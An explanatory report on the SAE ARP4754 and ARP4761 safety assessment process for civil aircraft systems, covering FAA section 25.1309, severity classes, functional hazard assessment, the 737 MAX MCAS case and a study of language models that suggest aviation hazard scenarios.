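# The SAE safety assessment process for aircraft systems and its use for AI

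## What the SAE guidance is and which rule it serves

Makers of civil aircraft use the SAE safety assessment process to find out how their systems could endanger an aircraft, and to change the design until the worst outcomes are very unlikely. Two Aerospace Recommended Practices (ARPs) from SAE International, a standards organisation that began as the Society of Automotive Engineers, describe the process. ARP4754 was first issued in November 1996 and ARP4761 in December 1996. Manufacturers rely on both documents to convince a regulator that the flight controls, hydraulics or electronics of a new airliner are acceptably safe.

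SAE's S-18 committee wrote both documents. According to Aerospace America, the committee was formed in 1992 on the recommendation of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. Eric Peterson, an FAA safety engineer and vice chair of the committee during the latest revision, told the magazine that aircraft were quickly becoming complicated then and that every company was using its own techniques to assess safety. The FAA had trouble telling whether each aircraft met the same objectives. The European standards body EUROCAE now publishes matching documents, ED-79 for ARP4754 and ED-135 for ARP4761.

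People in the field call ARP4754 the "what to do" book and ARP4761 the "how to do it" book. ARP4754, at about 115 pages, covers how a manufacturer establishes what the aircraft and its systems must do, checks that those requirements are the right ones (validation), and checks that the finished design meets them (verification). SAE International's *ARP4761 Guidelines and Methods for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process* (1996) runs to 331 pages. It covers the safety assessment itself and includes tutorials on the techniques. Manufacturers go back and forth between the two processes, because an assessment produces safety requirements that developers must incorporate, and the changed design then needs assessing again.

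Some subjects fall outside both guides. The current edition of the development guide, SAE International's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023), refers readers to separate standards for software (DO-178C) and electronic hardware (DO-254), and it does not cover structure or aerodynamics. Other documents cover security threats and the monitoring of aircraft already in service.

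### The rule and the status of the guidance

The SAE documents are guidance and are not legally binding. They serve a rule that is, section 25.1309 of title 14 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, in part 25, the airworthiness standards for transport category airplanes (airliners and the larger business jets). The FAA set the section's present wording in August 2024, in the final rule *System Safety Assessments* (2024). Its core is paragraph (b), which grades failure conditions by severity. A catastrophic failure condition must be extremely improbable and must not result from a single failure. A hazardous one must be extremely remote, and a major one must be remote. These terms have fixed meanings, given below. Other paragraphs require that equipment work as intended in the conditions the aircraft will meet, that the crew get timely information about unsafe conditions, and that the manufacturer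 make mandatory the maintenance tasks on which the safety of the design depends.

Section 25.1309 applies to systems, not to the airframe as such. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the advisory circular that explains the rule (AC 25.1309-1B), gives the example of a stall. The section does not cover how the aircraft behaves when it stalls, but it does cover the system that warns the pilot of an approaching stall. Paragraph (b) does not apply to a few failures that have their own rules, including engine rotor bursts and single failures in the brakes.

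The European counterpart is CS 25.1309, part of the certification specifications of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). A manufacturer that wants approval in both the United States and Europe has to meet both sets of requirements. During the 2024 rulemaking, almost every organisation that commented asked the FAA to move closer to the European text, and it largely did. Some of the remaining differences are in wording. In one clause, the FAA wrote "fault tolerance" where EASA wrote "redundancy", because the FAA thought "redundancy" could be read as prescribing a particular design.

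The circular, which is also voluntary, links the rule to the SAE documents. In it, the FAA describes one acceptable way of showing compliance and recognises the methods of ARP4754 and ARP4761, "when correctly applied", as valid. A company may propose another method, but it then has to persuade the FAA that the method is good enough. The scope note of SAE International's *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023) likewise says that other processes may be equally effective, and adds that its own process may serve in many applications other than aircraft. Anyone who wants to use the process for AI outside aviation can start from that second statement, but a sentence in a scope note is not evidence that the process works there.

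### Failures, errors and failure conditions

The FAA circular defines a *failure* as an occurrence that stops a component, part or element from working as intended. This includes both loss of function and malfunction, so an altimeter has failed if it goes blank or if it shows a believable but wrong altitude.

An *error* is a mistake or omission by a person, such as a pilot, a mechanic, or a developer who writes down the wrong requirement. Errors can cause failures, but the FAA does not count them as failures. Engineers can use service records to estimate the rate at which a pump wears out, but a mistake in a specification has no such rate. The process therefore controls development mistakes by grading how rigorously the work must be done, on a scale of development assurance levels.

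A *failure condition* is the effect on the aircraft and on people, whatever combination of failures and errors causes it. For example, if a valve sticks and a pump stops, and these two failures together leave an aircraft unable to steer on a wet runway, the failure condition is the loss of steering. The severity grade and the probability limit both apply to the failure condition. The definition takes into account the phase of flight, adverse weather and outside events. It also covers effects on people who are not on board, such as a mechanic standing near a thrust reverser that moves unexpectedly. Bombardier asked the FAA to drop "other persons" or explain how to assess effects on them. The FAA kept the words and pointed to guidance in the circular.

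A *latent failure* is one that nothing detects or announces when it happens. For example, a standby pump may seize in March and go unnoticed until the main pump stops in June. For those three months the aircraft had only one working pump, though everyone believed it had two. The 2024 rule sets new limits on latent failures.

### The fail-safe concept

Part 25 assumes the failure of any single element, component or connection during any one flight, however improbable, and the designer must show that the result is not catastrophic. The designer then considers further failures in the same flight, alone and in combination, including latent ones.

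The first half of this test sets no numerical threshold. Even a manufacturer with excellent data showing that a valve fails once in a trillion hours may not let the aircraft's survival depend on that valve alone. This caution makes sense because, as the FAA observes, component failure rates are not usually precise enough to give accurate probabilities for failure conditions. If an estimated failure rate turns out to be a thousand times too low, an aircraft with a second, independent barrier will probably still survive.

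A "single failure" here includes any set of failures that the applicant (the company seeking approval) cannot show to be independent of each other. For example, if two flight computers share one power supply, the failure of both counts as a single failure unless the applicant can show that losing the supply would not disable both.

The FAA allows narrow exceptions. One is for failures so implausible that any knowledgeable, experienced person would unequivocally conclude that they would not occur. The applicant must argue this from physics and engineering judgment, not from probabilities. Another is for a single failure that is dangerous only in conditions that are themselves extremely remote.

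The circular lists eleven design techniques for meeting the concept and warns that one alone is seldom adequate. For example, a duplicate hydraulic system gives little protection against a leak if both sets of pipes run through the same bay and one burst can cut them. It also gives less protection if the crew never learn that the first system has failed. Designers therefore combine redundancy with physical separation and failure indications, and add measures such as life limits on parts, safety margins, and structures that confine damage.

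### Severity classes and their allowed probabilities

Combinations of failures do get a probability limit, and it tightens as the outcome gets worse. The FAA uses five classes.

| Class | Effect on the aircraft | Effect on passengers and others | Effect on the flight crew | Allowed probability, in words | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | None on operation or safety | Inconvenience | None | No requirement | No requirement |
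| Minor | Slight reduction in capability or safety margins | Physical discomfort | Slight increase in workload | Probable | On the order of 10⁻³ or less (for reference; no calculation needed) |
| Major | Significant reduction in capability or safety margins | Physical distress, possibly injuries | Discomfort or a significant increase in workload | Remote | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Large reduction in capability or safety margins | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people | Distress or workload so great that the crew cannot be relied on | Extremely remote | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less |
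| Catastrophic | Normally the loss of the aircraft | Multiple fatalities | Death or incapacitation | Extremely improbable | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less |

The last column gives the predicted number of times the condition will occur across the lives of all aircraft of the type, divided by their total flight hours. For example, a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours would fly 60 million hours in total. A condition with a probability of 10⁻⁵ per hour would occur about 600 times in that fleet, never on many of the aircraft and more than once on some. At 10⁻⁷, it would occur about six times. At 10⁻⁹, the expected number is 0.06, which means a chance of roughly one in seventeen that the condition ever occurs on any of the aircraft. "Extremely improbable" therefore means that nobody expects the condition to occur during the entire operating life of the type.

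The figures come from the certification of Concorde and are guidelines for judgment. The FAA will not accept a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ as sufficient if experience indicates that the condition can occur, and it does not treat the figures as targets for the accident rate.

Regulators and manufacturers disagreed in 2024 over the line between hazardous and catastrophic. Canada's regulator wanted any death to count as catastrophic. The FAA declined because this would break with established practice and with the European guidance. The FAA had proposed that "a small number" of fatal injuries in the hazardous definition should mean exactly one. Manufacturers objected that this was too restrictive, so the FAA withdrew the note and left the phrase undefined. The catastrophic definition still uses "multiple" to mean two or more, so an accident that kills two passengers could arguably go in either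 class. The FAA accepts that companies have drawn the line differently depending on the size of the aircraft and the fleet.

### The sequence of the assessment

Engineers usually draw the process as a V, with the evaluation of proposed designs going down the left side and the evaluation of finished designs going up the right. They start at the top left with a functional hazard assessment (FHA), in which they list the functions of the whole aircraft, such as slowing down on the ground, and ask how each could fail and how bad that would be. They then repeat the FHA for each system. Further down is the preliminary system safety assessment (PSSA), in which they check a proposed design against those hazards and derive safety requirements for its parts. Their tools include fault trees, which trace a failure condition down to its causes, and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which traces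 the failure of a part up to its effects. They use other analyses to look for events that could make several parts fail at once. At the bottom of the V, engineers and suppliers build the hardware and software. On the way up the right side, a system safety assessment (SSA), typically one for each system, verifies that the finished design meets its requirements. At the top right, an aircraft safety assessment combines the SSAs to verify the aircraft as a whole. In practice, engineers don't follow this order strictly, because they need to update the FHA as the design develops.

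Some systems need only part of the process. A review of the design and installation can be enough for a passenger entertainment screen, because losing it clearly endangers nobody. Each hazardous or catastrophic failure condition normally needs a detailed qualitative and numerical analysis, though the FAA may accept judgment alone for a very simple, conventional installation with a good service record.

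### The revisions and the version that applies now

SAE International's *ARP4754A Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2010) replaced the 1996 first edition of the development guide in December 2010. Mike Noorman, who now chairs S-18, told Aerospace America that it was more explicit about the steps in developing a function and about the interface with hardware and software. ARP4761, also from 1996, was not revised until 20 December 2023. Its revision A appeared on the same day as ARP4754B because the committee wanted to leave no doubt about how the two processes connect. Peterson described ARP4754B as a general update to correct passages that readers could misinterpret. Some such passages remained, and in June 2026 EUROCAE issued a clarification notice for them in the European equivalent of ARP4754B, announced in EUROCAE's *New Publication* (2026).

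The 1996 edition of ARP4761 already included the concept of assessing the aircraft as a whole, not just system by system. This assessment has since become more formal. The FAA describes its 2024 rule as instituting an "airplane-level" assessment, with criteria that are as uniform as possible across all critical systems, and the circular lists the aircraft safety assessment as a distinct step.

Otherwise, the 2024 rule mostly made existing engineering practice part of American law. The old section 25.1309 had a single category below catastrophic, covering probabilities from 10⁻⁵ down to 10⁻⁹, and the new one splits it into major and hazardous. Manufacturers had used that split for years under a 2002 draft circular. The ban on catastrophic single failures, now explicit in the rule, was also industry practice, and the limits on latent failures had been in the European specifications since January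 2020. The FAA concluded that the added cost would be minimal because US manufacturers already had to meet the European requirements.

A company applying today for approval of a new airliner works to section 25.1309 as amended with effect from 26 September 2024, and to AC 25.1309-1B of 30 August 2024, which cancelled its 1988 predecessor. That circular cites ARP4754 and ARP4761 without revision letters and refers readers to the latest versions, currently ARP4754B and ARP4761A. For development assurance, however, it refers to an older circular, the FAA's *Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2011), which the agency still lists as active and which recognises ARP4754A by name. An applicant would do well to agree early with the FAA on which version of ARP4754 to use, as the agency advises for the choice of compliance method generally. For changes to already approved aircraft, the applicable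 version of the rule depends on the original certification basis and the extent of the change.

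## Finding the hazards and grading their severity

A functional hazard assessment (FHA) produces a table. Each row names one way an aircraft function can go wrong, describes the consequences, and assigns them one of the five severity classes. Engineers start the table before they have a design to analyse.

In *Towards Computational Functional Hazard Assessment (CFHA)*, a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, Mbaye, Hulse and colleagues explain that later analyses start from the hazards in the table, and that the severity classes determine how rigorously the company must check each function. A company that gets the table wrong can therefore test its aircraft thoroughly against the wrong requirements and still build an unsafe one.

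### The procedure

The engineers work through six steps.

1. List the functions of the aircraft or system, including those it shares with other systems.
2. For each function, suppose that it stops completely, that it works only in part, that it works wrongly, and that it operates when nobody wants it to. Consider each case twice, once with a warning to the crew and once without.
3. Take each phase of flight in turn, with the weather, runway and other conditions that could matter in it.
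4. Describe the effects on the aircraft, the flight crew, the passengers and cabin crew, and anyone nearby on the ground.
5. Assign a severity class.
6. Write down the basis for the class, such as an analysis, a flight test or a simulator session.

The FAA expects specialists in systems, structures, propulsion and flight test to take part. For a complex system, engineers have to work systematically through the possible failures, both individual and combined. If a failure's effects are hard to predict, they may need tests or simulation to confirm its severity class.

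A failure's severity class depends on its effects, not on whether a regulation requires the equipment. For example, some aircraft must carry a transponder, yet its failures may be no worse than minor, while an autopilot, which no regulation requires, can fail catastrophically. Engineers must also consider conditions that would make the effects worse, such as bad weather or a long diversion, but they can leave out combinations of conditions they do not expect to occur together.

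These steps don't prove that the table is complete. Mbaye and colleagues complain that ARP4761A mainly lists the columns the table needs and provides examples, but gives very little guidance on how to identify functions or manage a complicated system. They write that, in practice, the list of functions often depends on which expert draws it up.

### Why the assessment starts from functions

An airliner has to slow down on the ground whether its brakes are hydraulic or electric. Before choosing the brakes, engineers can therefore ask what would happen if the aircraft could not slow down, and the answer can influence their choice. If they started from a list of parts, they would have to wait until the brakes had been chosen. The list would also split one hazard across many entries, because a leak, a broken wire and a software mistake can all leave the aircraft without brakes.

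The assessment does consider parts at the next levels down. At the system level, engineers use failure modes and effects analysis to look for malfunctions they did not identify from the list of functions. The FAA also asks them to look at equipment that is dangerous in itself. For example, a pressure bottle can burst and injure a mechanic even if its system keeps working.

The process assesses the aircraft before its systems because the severity of losing one system depends on what the others can still do. An airliner slows down with its wheel brakes, its thrust reversers and its ground spoilers, which are panels that rise from the wing after landing and put the aircraft's weight onto its wheels. An engineer who looked only at the brakes could not tell how much stopping power would remain without them. Under a separate rule, a single failure in the brakes may at most double the braking distance.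 But if a leak in a brake line also affects the spoilers, the company has to assess that failure under section 25.1309(b) as well, according to an example in the FAA's circular.

Separate tables for each system may be enough when each function belongs to one system and the connections are simple. When systems share resources, the FAA wants a top-down approach, with particular attention to anything several functions depend on.

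### Slowing down on the ground: five worked rows

ARP4761 includes a long worked example for a fictional aircraft. *Incorporating Epistemic Uncertainty into the Safety Assurance of Socio-Technical Systems* (Leong, Kelly and Alexander, 2017) reproduces part of the example's entry for the function "decelerate aircraft on the ground". The entry has five failure conditions: loss of all deceleration, reduced deceleration, inadvertent deceleration, loss of all automatic stopping features, and asymmetrical deceleration. It has four phases: taxi, takeoff until the nose lifts, landing roll, and rejected takeoff. Each failure condition is considered in each phase, with and without a warning, which makes 40 cases for a single function. The engineers then have to consider wet and icy runways, runway length, wind, and the loss of an engine, the hydraulics or the electrical supply.

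The table below works through five cases. The classes are illustrative and follow from the FAA's definitions.

| Failure condition | Phase | Effect | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of all deceleration, no warning | Landing roll | The crew discover the loss after touchdown, and the aircraft leaves the end of the runway at high speed | Catastrophic |
| Loss of all deceleration, with warning | Landing roll | The crew learn of it in the air, choose a longer runway and prepare the cabin; the aircraft may still overrun, more slowly | Hazardous |
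| Loss of all deceleration, no warning | Taxi | The aircraft hits a vehicle or building at low speed | Major |
| Inadvertent deceleration | Takeoff, above the speed at which the crew can still stop | The aircraft can neither take off nor stop on the remaining runway | Catastrophic |
| Asymmetrical deceleration | Landing roll | The aircraft pulls to one side, and the crew hold it straight with the rudder and nose wheel | Major |

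The unannounced loss on landing gets a worse class than the announced one, although the aircraft has lost the same function, because a warning gives the crew time to pick another airport, have fire engines waiting and prepare the passengers. In a real certification, engineers would also consult an FAA policy statement on grading failures that lead to runway excursions.

When a failure's lower severity class depends on a warning, the warning needs its own row. The FAA treats the loss of a warning as a failure condition, which it classes as major unless the company shows otherwise. If a failure would be catastrophic without its warning, the combination of the failure and the loss of the warning must be extremely improbable. The company also has to consider false alarms.

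Leong and colleagues went through the ARP4761 entry with a checklist of possible causes they had compiled from the safety literature. They found three that were not obvious in the original: a distracted pilot, ground staff without enough training for emergencies, and water on the runway. The entry already listed wet runways as a condition, but it did not make clear that an aircraft skimming over water may not detect that it has landed, so the automatic brakes may not come on even though no part has failed. Leong and colleagues designed the checklist and tested it themselves in a desk exercise, so the result does not show how much other analysts would gain from it.

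### How lesser conditions add up

A table with one row per failure can miss serious hazards that come from combinations of milder failures. The FAA warns that failure conditions classified as minor or major can be hazardous or catastrophic when they occur together, either through a common cause or because one leads to another.

Suppose, for example, that an aircraft loses its thrust reversers. The brakes and spoilers can still stop it, so the engineers grade the loss as minor. They grade the loss of the spoilers the same way, and then the loss of the automatic brakes, since the pilots can brake with the pedals. Each judgment assumes that the other devices work. But suppose all three depend on one signal that indicates the aircraft is on the ground. If that signal is wrong after touchdown, the crew have only manual braking on wheels that carry too little weight, and the aircraft may run off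 the end of the runway.

Separate failures can also be linked because the same crew has to handle them. Pilots who could easily handle any one of three faults may not manage all three at once, and the FAA notes that the number of failure conditions may affect how well they perform. Engineers therefore have to compare rows within a table and between the tables of different systems. They cannot try every combination, so they use other analyses of shared causes to choose which ones to examine.

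### Credit for crew action

The lower severity class for an announced loss of braking rests on the assumption that the crew will see the warning, understand it and act on it. Engineers call this taking credit for crew action. The FAA allows it only if the company verifies that the aircraft gives the indication in all the relevant circumstances, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to complete the action in time. The action must not demand exceptional skill or strength or interfere with other safety tasks. The company must also include the action in the flight manual, and it may not use crew action in place of a suitable design.

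To check this, engineers consult pilots and human factors specialists, and complicated cases may need a simulator or flight test. Engineers also have to consider what happens if the crew respond late or do nothing. If the result would be severe, the rule's requirements for warning the crew apply.

Engineers do not, however, estimate how often crews will respond wrongly. The FAA says that putting a number on crew error is not currently feasible. It does not explain why, but it asks companies to consider the phase of flight, the complexity of the situation, the time available and the crew's training, which suggests that the likelihood of error varies too much with circumstances. A pump on a test rig fails at a fairly steady rate, but a pilot who responds correctly on a quiet flight may respond wrongly when many alarms are sounding. An engineer could therefore learn little from an average error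 rate about the particular situation being assessed.

Engineers may treat a crew action as done if the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive. Otherwise, they give the action no credit and have to change the task or the system.

This is a sensible way to avoid false precision, but it means a great deal depends on the assumption. Suppose a malfunction will destroy the aircraft unless the crew respond correctly. With full credit for their response, engineers might call it major, and it may then happen once in 100,000 flight hours. To keep crashes down to one in a billion hours, no more than one crew in 10,000 could fail to respond correctly, but engineers don't have to write down or defend that figure. The hypothetical fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about 600 such malfunctions, and if one crew in a hundred failed, it would lose six aircraft.

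### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing put larger engines on the 737 MAX and mounted them differently than on earlier 737s. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) explains that Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to keep the handling consistent with the older aircraft. MCAS could push the nose down automatically by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

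Lion Air flight 610 crashed about twelve minutes after takeoff from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed about six minutes after takeoff from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people, according to DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification*. Investigators suspected that a single faulty sensor had made MCAS act as if the aircraft were about to stall. The FAA (2022) later reviewed the aircraft and listed safety issues that included the reliance on one angle-of-attack sensor, the way MCAS could repeat its commands, and how far it could move the stabiliser.

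Published accounts of the certification broadly agree on how the hazard assessment went. Boeing graded unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as major. It assumed that pilots would notice the aircraft pitching down, pull back on the control column, trim against the movement and, if it continued, switch off the electric trim, as they already knew to do for a runaway stabiliser. Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the stabiliser movement but not the sensor fault that might cause it, so the test pilots did not get the other warnings that the fault would set off.

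Boeing first intended MCAS for high-speed manoeuvres, with a limit of about 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement per activation. It later extended the system to low speeds and raised the limit to about 2.5 degrees. The severity class stayed at major, and Boeing did not fully update the certification documents to reflect the changes.

The severity class mattered because the ban on single failures applies only to catastrophic conditions, so one sensor was acceptable for a condition classed as major. If Boeing had assumed that some crews would not recover, it would have had to class the condition as catastrophic and could not have relied on a single sensor.

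The US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), examined the assumptions in its report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). In a statement quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, the board said the pilots' responses were "not consistent with the underlying assumptions about pilot recognition and response" in the functional hazard assessments for the flight controls. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said in the NTSB announcement that the crews had faced many alarms and alerts at once. He added that the report did not analyse the pilots' own actions.

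Indonesia's investigators concluded that Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond had followed industry guidelines and had still been wrong. AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) reported that the NTSB found the FAA let companies make such assumptions without telling them clearly how to allow for several alerts at once. Following inadequate guidelines is more worrying than breaking the rules, because other aircraft could have the same weakness. The NTSB therefore recommended reassessments for most other passenger aircraft as well as the MAX, and robust methods for validating assumptions about how pilots respond (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2019).

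*Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) scrutinized the FAA's part in certifying the aircraft. It was the report of the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel of specialists from the FAA, NASA and foreign aviation authorities. According to PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019), the panel found that Boeing had withheld key information from pilots and regulators, and that the FAA had lacked the expertise to understand the system.

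The 2024 circular reflects some of this. In 2020 Congress had told the FAA to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and of pilots' response times to them, and the FAA wrote the circular partly in response. A company that changes an already approved aircraft must at least assess how the change affects the existing safety assessment, which may take a single statement or a whole new plan. But an accepted crew action still counts as done, and the check on it still relies mainly on specialists' judgment, although the NTSB had asked for something firmer.

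### Aircraft that do more of the pilot's work

The assessment relies on pilots even where no row mentions them. If an aircraft flies into severe weather, engineers expect the crew to deal with it, and if the crew doesn't, investigators may call it human error. Mbaye and colleagues argue that this division of responsibility stops working as aircraft become more autonomous. Noticing a danger and changing the plan then become functions of the aircraft, and engineers have to ask how those functions can fail.

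They think the conventional method is adequate for conventional aircraft but see several problems with using it for newer ones. An uncrewed aircraft at a wildfire might carry out surveillance on one flight and deliver supplies on the next, so even its list of functions can change with the mission. The severity of a crash depends on whether it happens over a city or empty country. Disturbances and interactions can cause harm even when nothing has failed, and the engineers may not know enough about the operation to foresee them early in the design. Few people have long experience with the technology, which is a serious gap because the method depends so heavily on expert judgment.

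They propose giving the experts more computational help. Engineers would gather knowledge from past accidents and operational data, describe the functions in a formal modelling language, and simulate hazardous scenarios, repeating the process as the design develops. They note that most existing software helps analysts enter and organise hazards they have already thought of. Their paper argues for a better tool and outlines it, so the claim that it would find more hazards has yet to be tested.

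### Language models as an aid

*Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to suggest hazard scenarios. The tool starts from an unwanted outcome, such as a diversion or a declared emergency. The model then proposes a set of contributing factors and writes a short account of how they combined. The paper states that this is operational hazard analysis, which looks at weather, air traffic control and crews, and that it complements the FHA but does not perform it.

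They sampled 10,000 reports from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary, confidential reports from pilots, controllers and others. After removing reports with no recorded outcome, they set aside 1,993 for testing. They tried three small models (Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Phi-3.5), with and without three past reports as examples in the prompt, and with and without further training on 1,000 reports. Each of the twelve combinations produced 200 scenarios.

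The first test was whether the output was valid, meaning that it followed the required format, used permitted values and matched the requested outcome. Without examples or extra training, Llama failed 4% of the time, and the other two models failed 47% and 39% of the time. Extra training mostly raised the failure rate, which went from 4% to 97% for Llama without examples. Including examples reportedly raised the share of valid outputs by about half on average, but most of that gain came from the models with extra training. For the models without it, the share rose only from about 70% to 74%.

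The second test was realism, which the researchers measured by comparing each scenario with the most similar real report in the test set. They chose Llama with examples and no extra training as the best overall arrangement, although 13% of its outputs were invalid. Its sets of factors were about as close to real reports as those from older search and causal methods, with no statistically significant difference. All of these methods did better than random selection. When the researchers had one of the older methods choose the factors and the model write only the story, there were no invalid outputs and the stories' realism scores were much more consistent.

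This measure gives a scenario a good score if something like it has already happened, so a good score does not show that the tool can find a new kind of hazard. The paper acknowledges that a plausible scenario may score badly because nothing in the test set resembles it. It uses "novel" for a new combination of known factors, not for a type of failure nobody has seen. A function new to the fleet, as MCAS was in 2017, has few or no reports about it.

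The experiment also did not measure whether the tool helps analysts find more hazards. It tested three small models, and larger ones might do better or worse. The paper presents the output as context that could help an analyst think of failure conditions and judge their severity, and it leaves the grading itself to qualified people.

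## Setting a probability limit for each hazard and designing to it

When engineers assign a severity class to a failure condition, they also set a limit on how probable it may be. The strictest limit, on the order of one in a billion per flight hour for a catastrophic condition, goes back to a rough estimate that the British Civil Aviation Authority made in the 1960s. Engineers can't design a valve or a control unit directly to such a limit, so they first have to divide it among the parts whose failures could cause the condition.

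### Where one in a billion comes from

The British authority made the estimate for the certification of Concorde. The FAA retraces the reasoning in an appendix to its 2024 circular.

1. Severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour.
2. About 10% of them resulted from hazards in the design of the aircraft's systems, which gives 10⁻⁷ per hour. The authority decided that all the catastrophic failure conditions of a new aircraft, taken together, should be no more likely than that.
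3. The authority assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 such conditions.
4. It gave each condition an equal share, and 10⁻⁷ divided by 100 is 10⁻⁹ per hour.

The Concorde standard contained only the limit on the total. To prove that the total was below 10⁻⁷, a company would have had to analyse every hazard and add up the results, which the authority came to see as onerous and somewhat impractical. With a fixed share, a company could check each condition separately, so the authority used the share of 10⁻⁹ when it carried the Concorde requirements over into its general rules for British aircraft.

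The FAA adopted most of the British probabilities in its first circular on the subject, in September 1982. European guidance in the 1980s used the same values, and the FAA says its current terms are harmonised with EASA's.

This history helps explain why the FAA says the values are not accident-rate goals. They are equal shares of a rough estimate from the 1960s, and the FAA wants companies to use them only for hazards that can be controlled statistically. The FAA has kept them because aircraft designed with these numbers, together with fail-safe design and engineering judgment, have had an acceptable safety record, so the case for 10⁻⁹ today rests more on that record than on the original arithmetic.

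### If an aircraft has more than 100 catastrophic conditions

The appendix calls the 100 conditions "theoretical" and does not list them. If an aircraft has N catastrophic conditions that each just meet the limit, their combined probability could be as high as N × 10⁻⁹ per hour.

In the hypothetical fleet from earlier, which flies 60 million hours in total, a single condition at the limit is expected to occur 0.06 times. With 100 such conditions, the expected number of occurrences is six, so the fleet would probably lose several aircraft to events that each count as extremely improbable. The expected number rises to 18 with 300 conditions and to 60 with 1,000, which is as many severe accidents as the fleet would have at the entire rate that the British authority started from.

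These are worst cases, because many conditions will be far less likely than their limit allows, and adding them up counts some accidents twice when conditions share a cause. However, the FAA may accept a calculated value up to three times the limit as still "on the order of" 10⁻⁹. The count also depends on how engineers write the hazard table. If they list loss of braking on landing and in a rejected takeoff as two conditions, each gets its own limit.

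The circular requires each catastrophic condition to be extremely improbable but, unlike the Concorde standard, does not limit the total probability of all such conditions. The FAA says it introduced numerical probabilities in 1982 to stop the growing number of safety-critical systems from making catastrophic accidents more likely, but under a limit per condition, every new safety-critical function adds to the total risk that the guidance permits. If severe accidents have become rarer since the 1960s, 10⁻⁷ is now more than a tenth of their overall rate.

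### Why a small number cannot excuse a single failure

The 10⁻⁹ probability limit has never applied to single failures. The Concorde standard gave no number for an individual catastrophic condition, on the principle that no single failure, however unlikely, should foreseeably cause one. The FAA still applies its ban on such failures separately from the probability limit.

One reason for keeping the rules separate is that nobody can measure a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour. Engineers would need about a billion hours of operation to see one failure, and the hypothetical fleet flies only 60 million hours in its whole life. A company that claimed such a rate for one valve would be extrapolating far beyond its data. If the hazard instead occurs only when two independent parts both fail during a one-hour flight, and each part fails about three times in 100,000 hours, the probability of losing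 both is roughly 10⁻⁹. Service records can support the failure rate claimed for each part.

Engineers can also overlook a way in which a part fails. The FAA notes that a bottom-up analysis of components typically covers only the dominant failure modes. Its example is an intermittent short circuit in a monitored signal, which the monitor can miss. A failure rate leaves out any mode that nobody thought of. A second, independent part can still save the aircraft, whatever made the first one fail.

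### The preliminary system safety assessment

Engineers apply these limits to a proposed design in the preliminary system safety assessment (PSSA), before the system is built and while changes are still cheap.

1. Take a failure condition and its limit from the functional hazard assessment.
2. Propose an architecture, meaning the main parts, their connections, and what takes over when one of them fails.
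3. Work out which failures, alone or together, would cause the condition. If the condition is catastrophic and one failure is enough, change the architecture.
4. Divide the limit among the parts. Where any one of several failures would be enough, their probabilities must add up to no more than the limit. Where two independent failures are both necessary, engineers multiply the probabilities.
5. Turn the shares into safety requirements for each part. Add requirements that have no number, such as separate power supplies for two computers.
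6. Revise the division or the architecture if a supplier cannot meet a requirement or if the analysis turns up a new problem.

The 2024 rule restricts how companies can divide a limit when a catastrophic condition results from two failures, either of which could stay latent for more than one flight. The company must first show that adding more fault tolerance would be impractical. The probability that the latent failure is present may then be at most 1 in 1,000, and the other failure may be no more frequent than about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour.

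A design that barely met both criteria would have a combined probability of 10⁻⁸, ten times too high. The FAA therefore gives two examples of acceptable splits. The latent failure can have a probability of 1 in 1,000 if the other failure occurs at 10⁻⁶ per hour, or 1 in 10,000 if the other failure occurs at 10⁻⁵ per hour. Without these criteria, a company could rely on one very reliable part when its backup may well have been broken for months.

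### The wheel-brake example

SAE's standard teaching example is the wheel-brake system of an imaginary airliner. ARP4761 includes one version, and SAE published a more detailed one in 2011 as an information report, AIR6110. In *Formal Design and Safety Analysis of AIR6110 Wheel Brake System*, Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues at Boeing and the Fondazione Bruno Kessler, an Italian research institute, describe the AIR6110 version and test it with software.

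The aircraft, called the S18, carries 300 to 350 passengers, and its average flight lasts five hours. It has eight braked wheels, four on each main landing gear. The brakes can work in three ways.

- In normal mode, a pump supplies pressure to the "green" hydraulic circuit. An electronic control unit reads the pedals and the wheel speeds and commands a separate valve for each wheel, which also prevents skidding.
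- In alternate mode, another pump supplies the "blue" circuit. The pedals operate its valves mechanically, and each valve serves a pair of wheels.
- In emergency mode, the blue pump has failed too, and an accumulator (a container of fluid stored under pressure) supplies the blue circuit.

A selector valve switches from the green circuit to the blue one when it senses that green pressure is too low. The pressure can drop because the green pump has failed, or because a shutoff valve has cut it off after the control unit stopped working properly.

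Bozzano and colleagues concentrate on five of the safety requirements. V1 is the speed above which the crew can no longer safely abandon the takeoff.

| Failure condition | When | Required probability |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of all wheel braking, with or without a warning | Landing or rejected takeoff | Extremely remote |
| Loss of braking on one side, together with loss of the rudder or nose wheel steering | Landing or rejected takeoff | Extremely remote |
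| Unwanted braking with all wheels locked | Takeoff, before V1 | Extremely remote |
| Unwanted braking of all wheels | Takeoff, after V1 | Extremely improbable |
| Undetected unwanted braking of one wheel, without locking | Takeoff | Extremely improbable |

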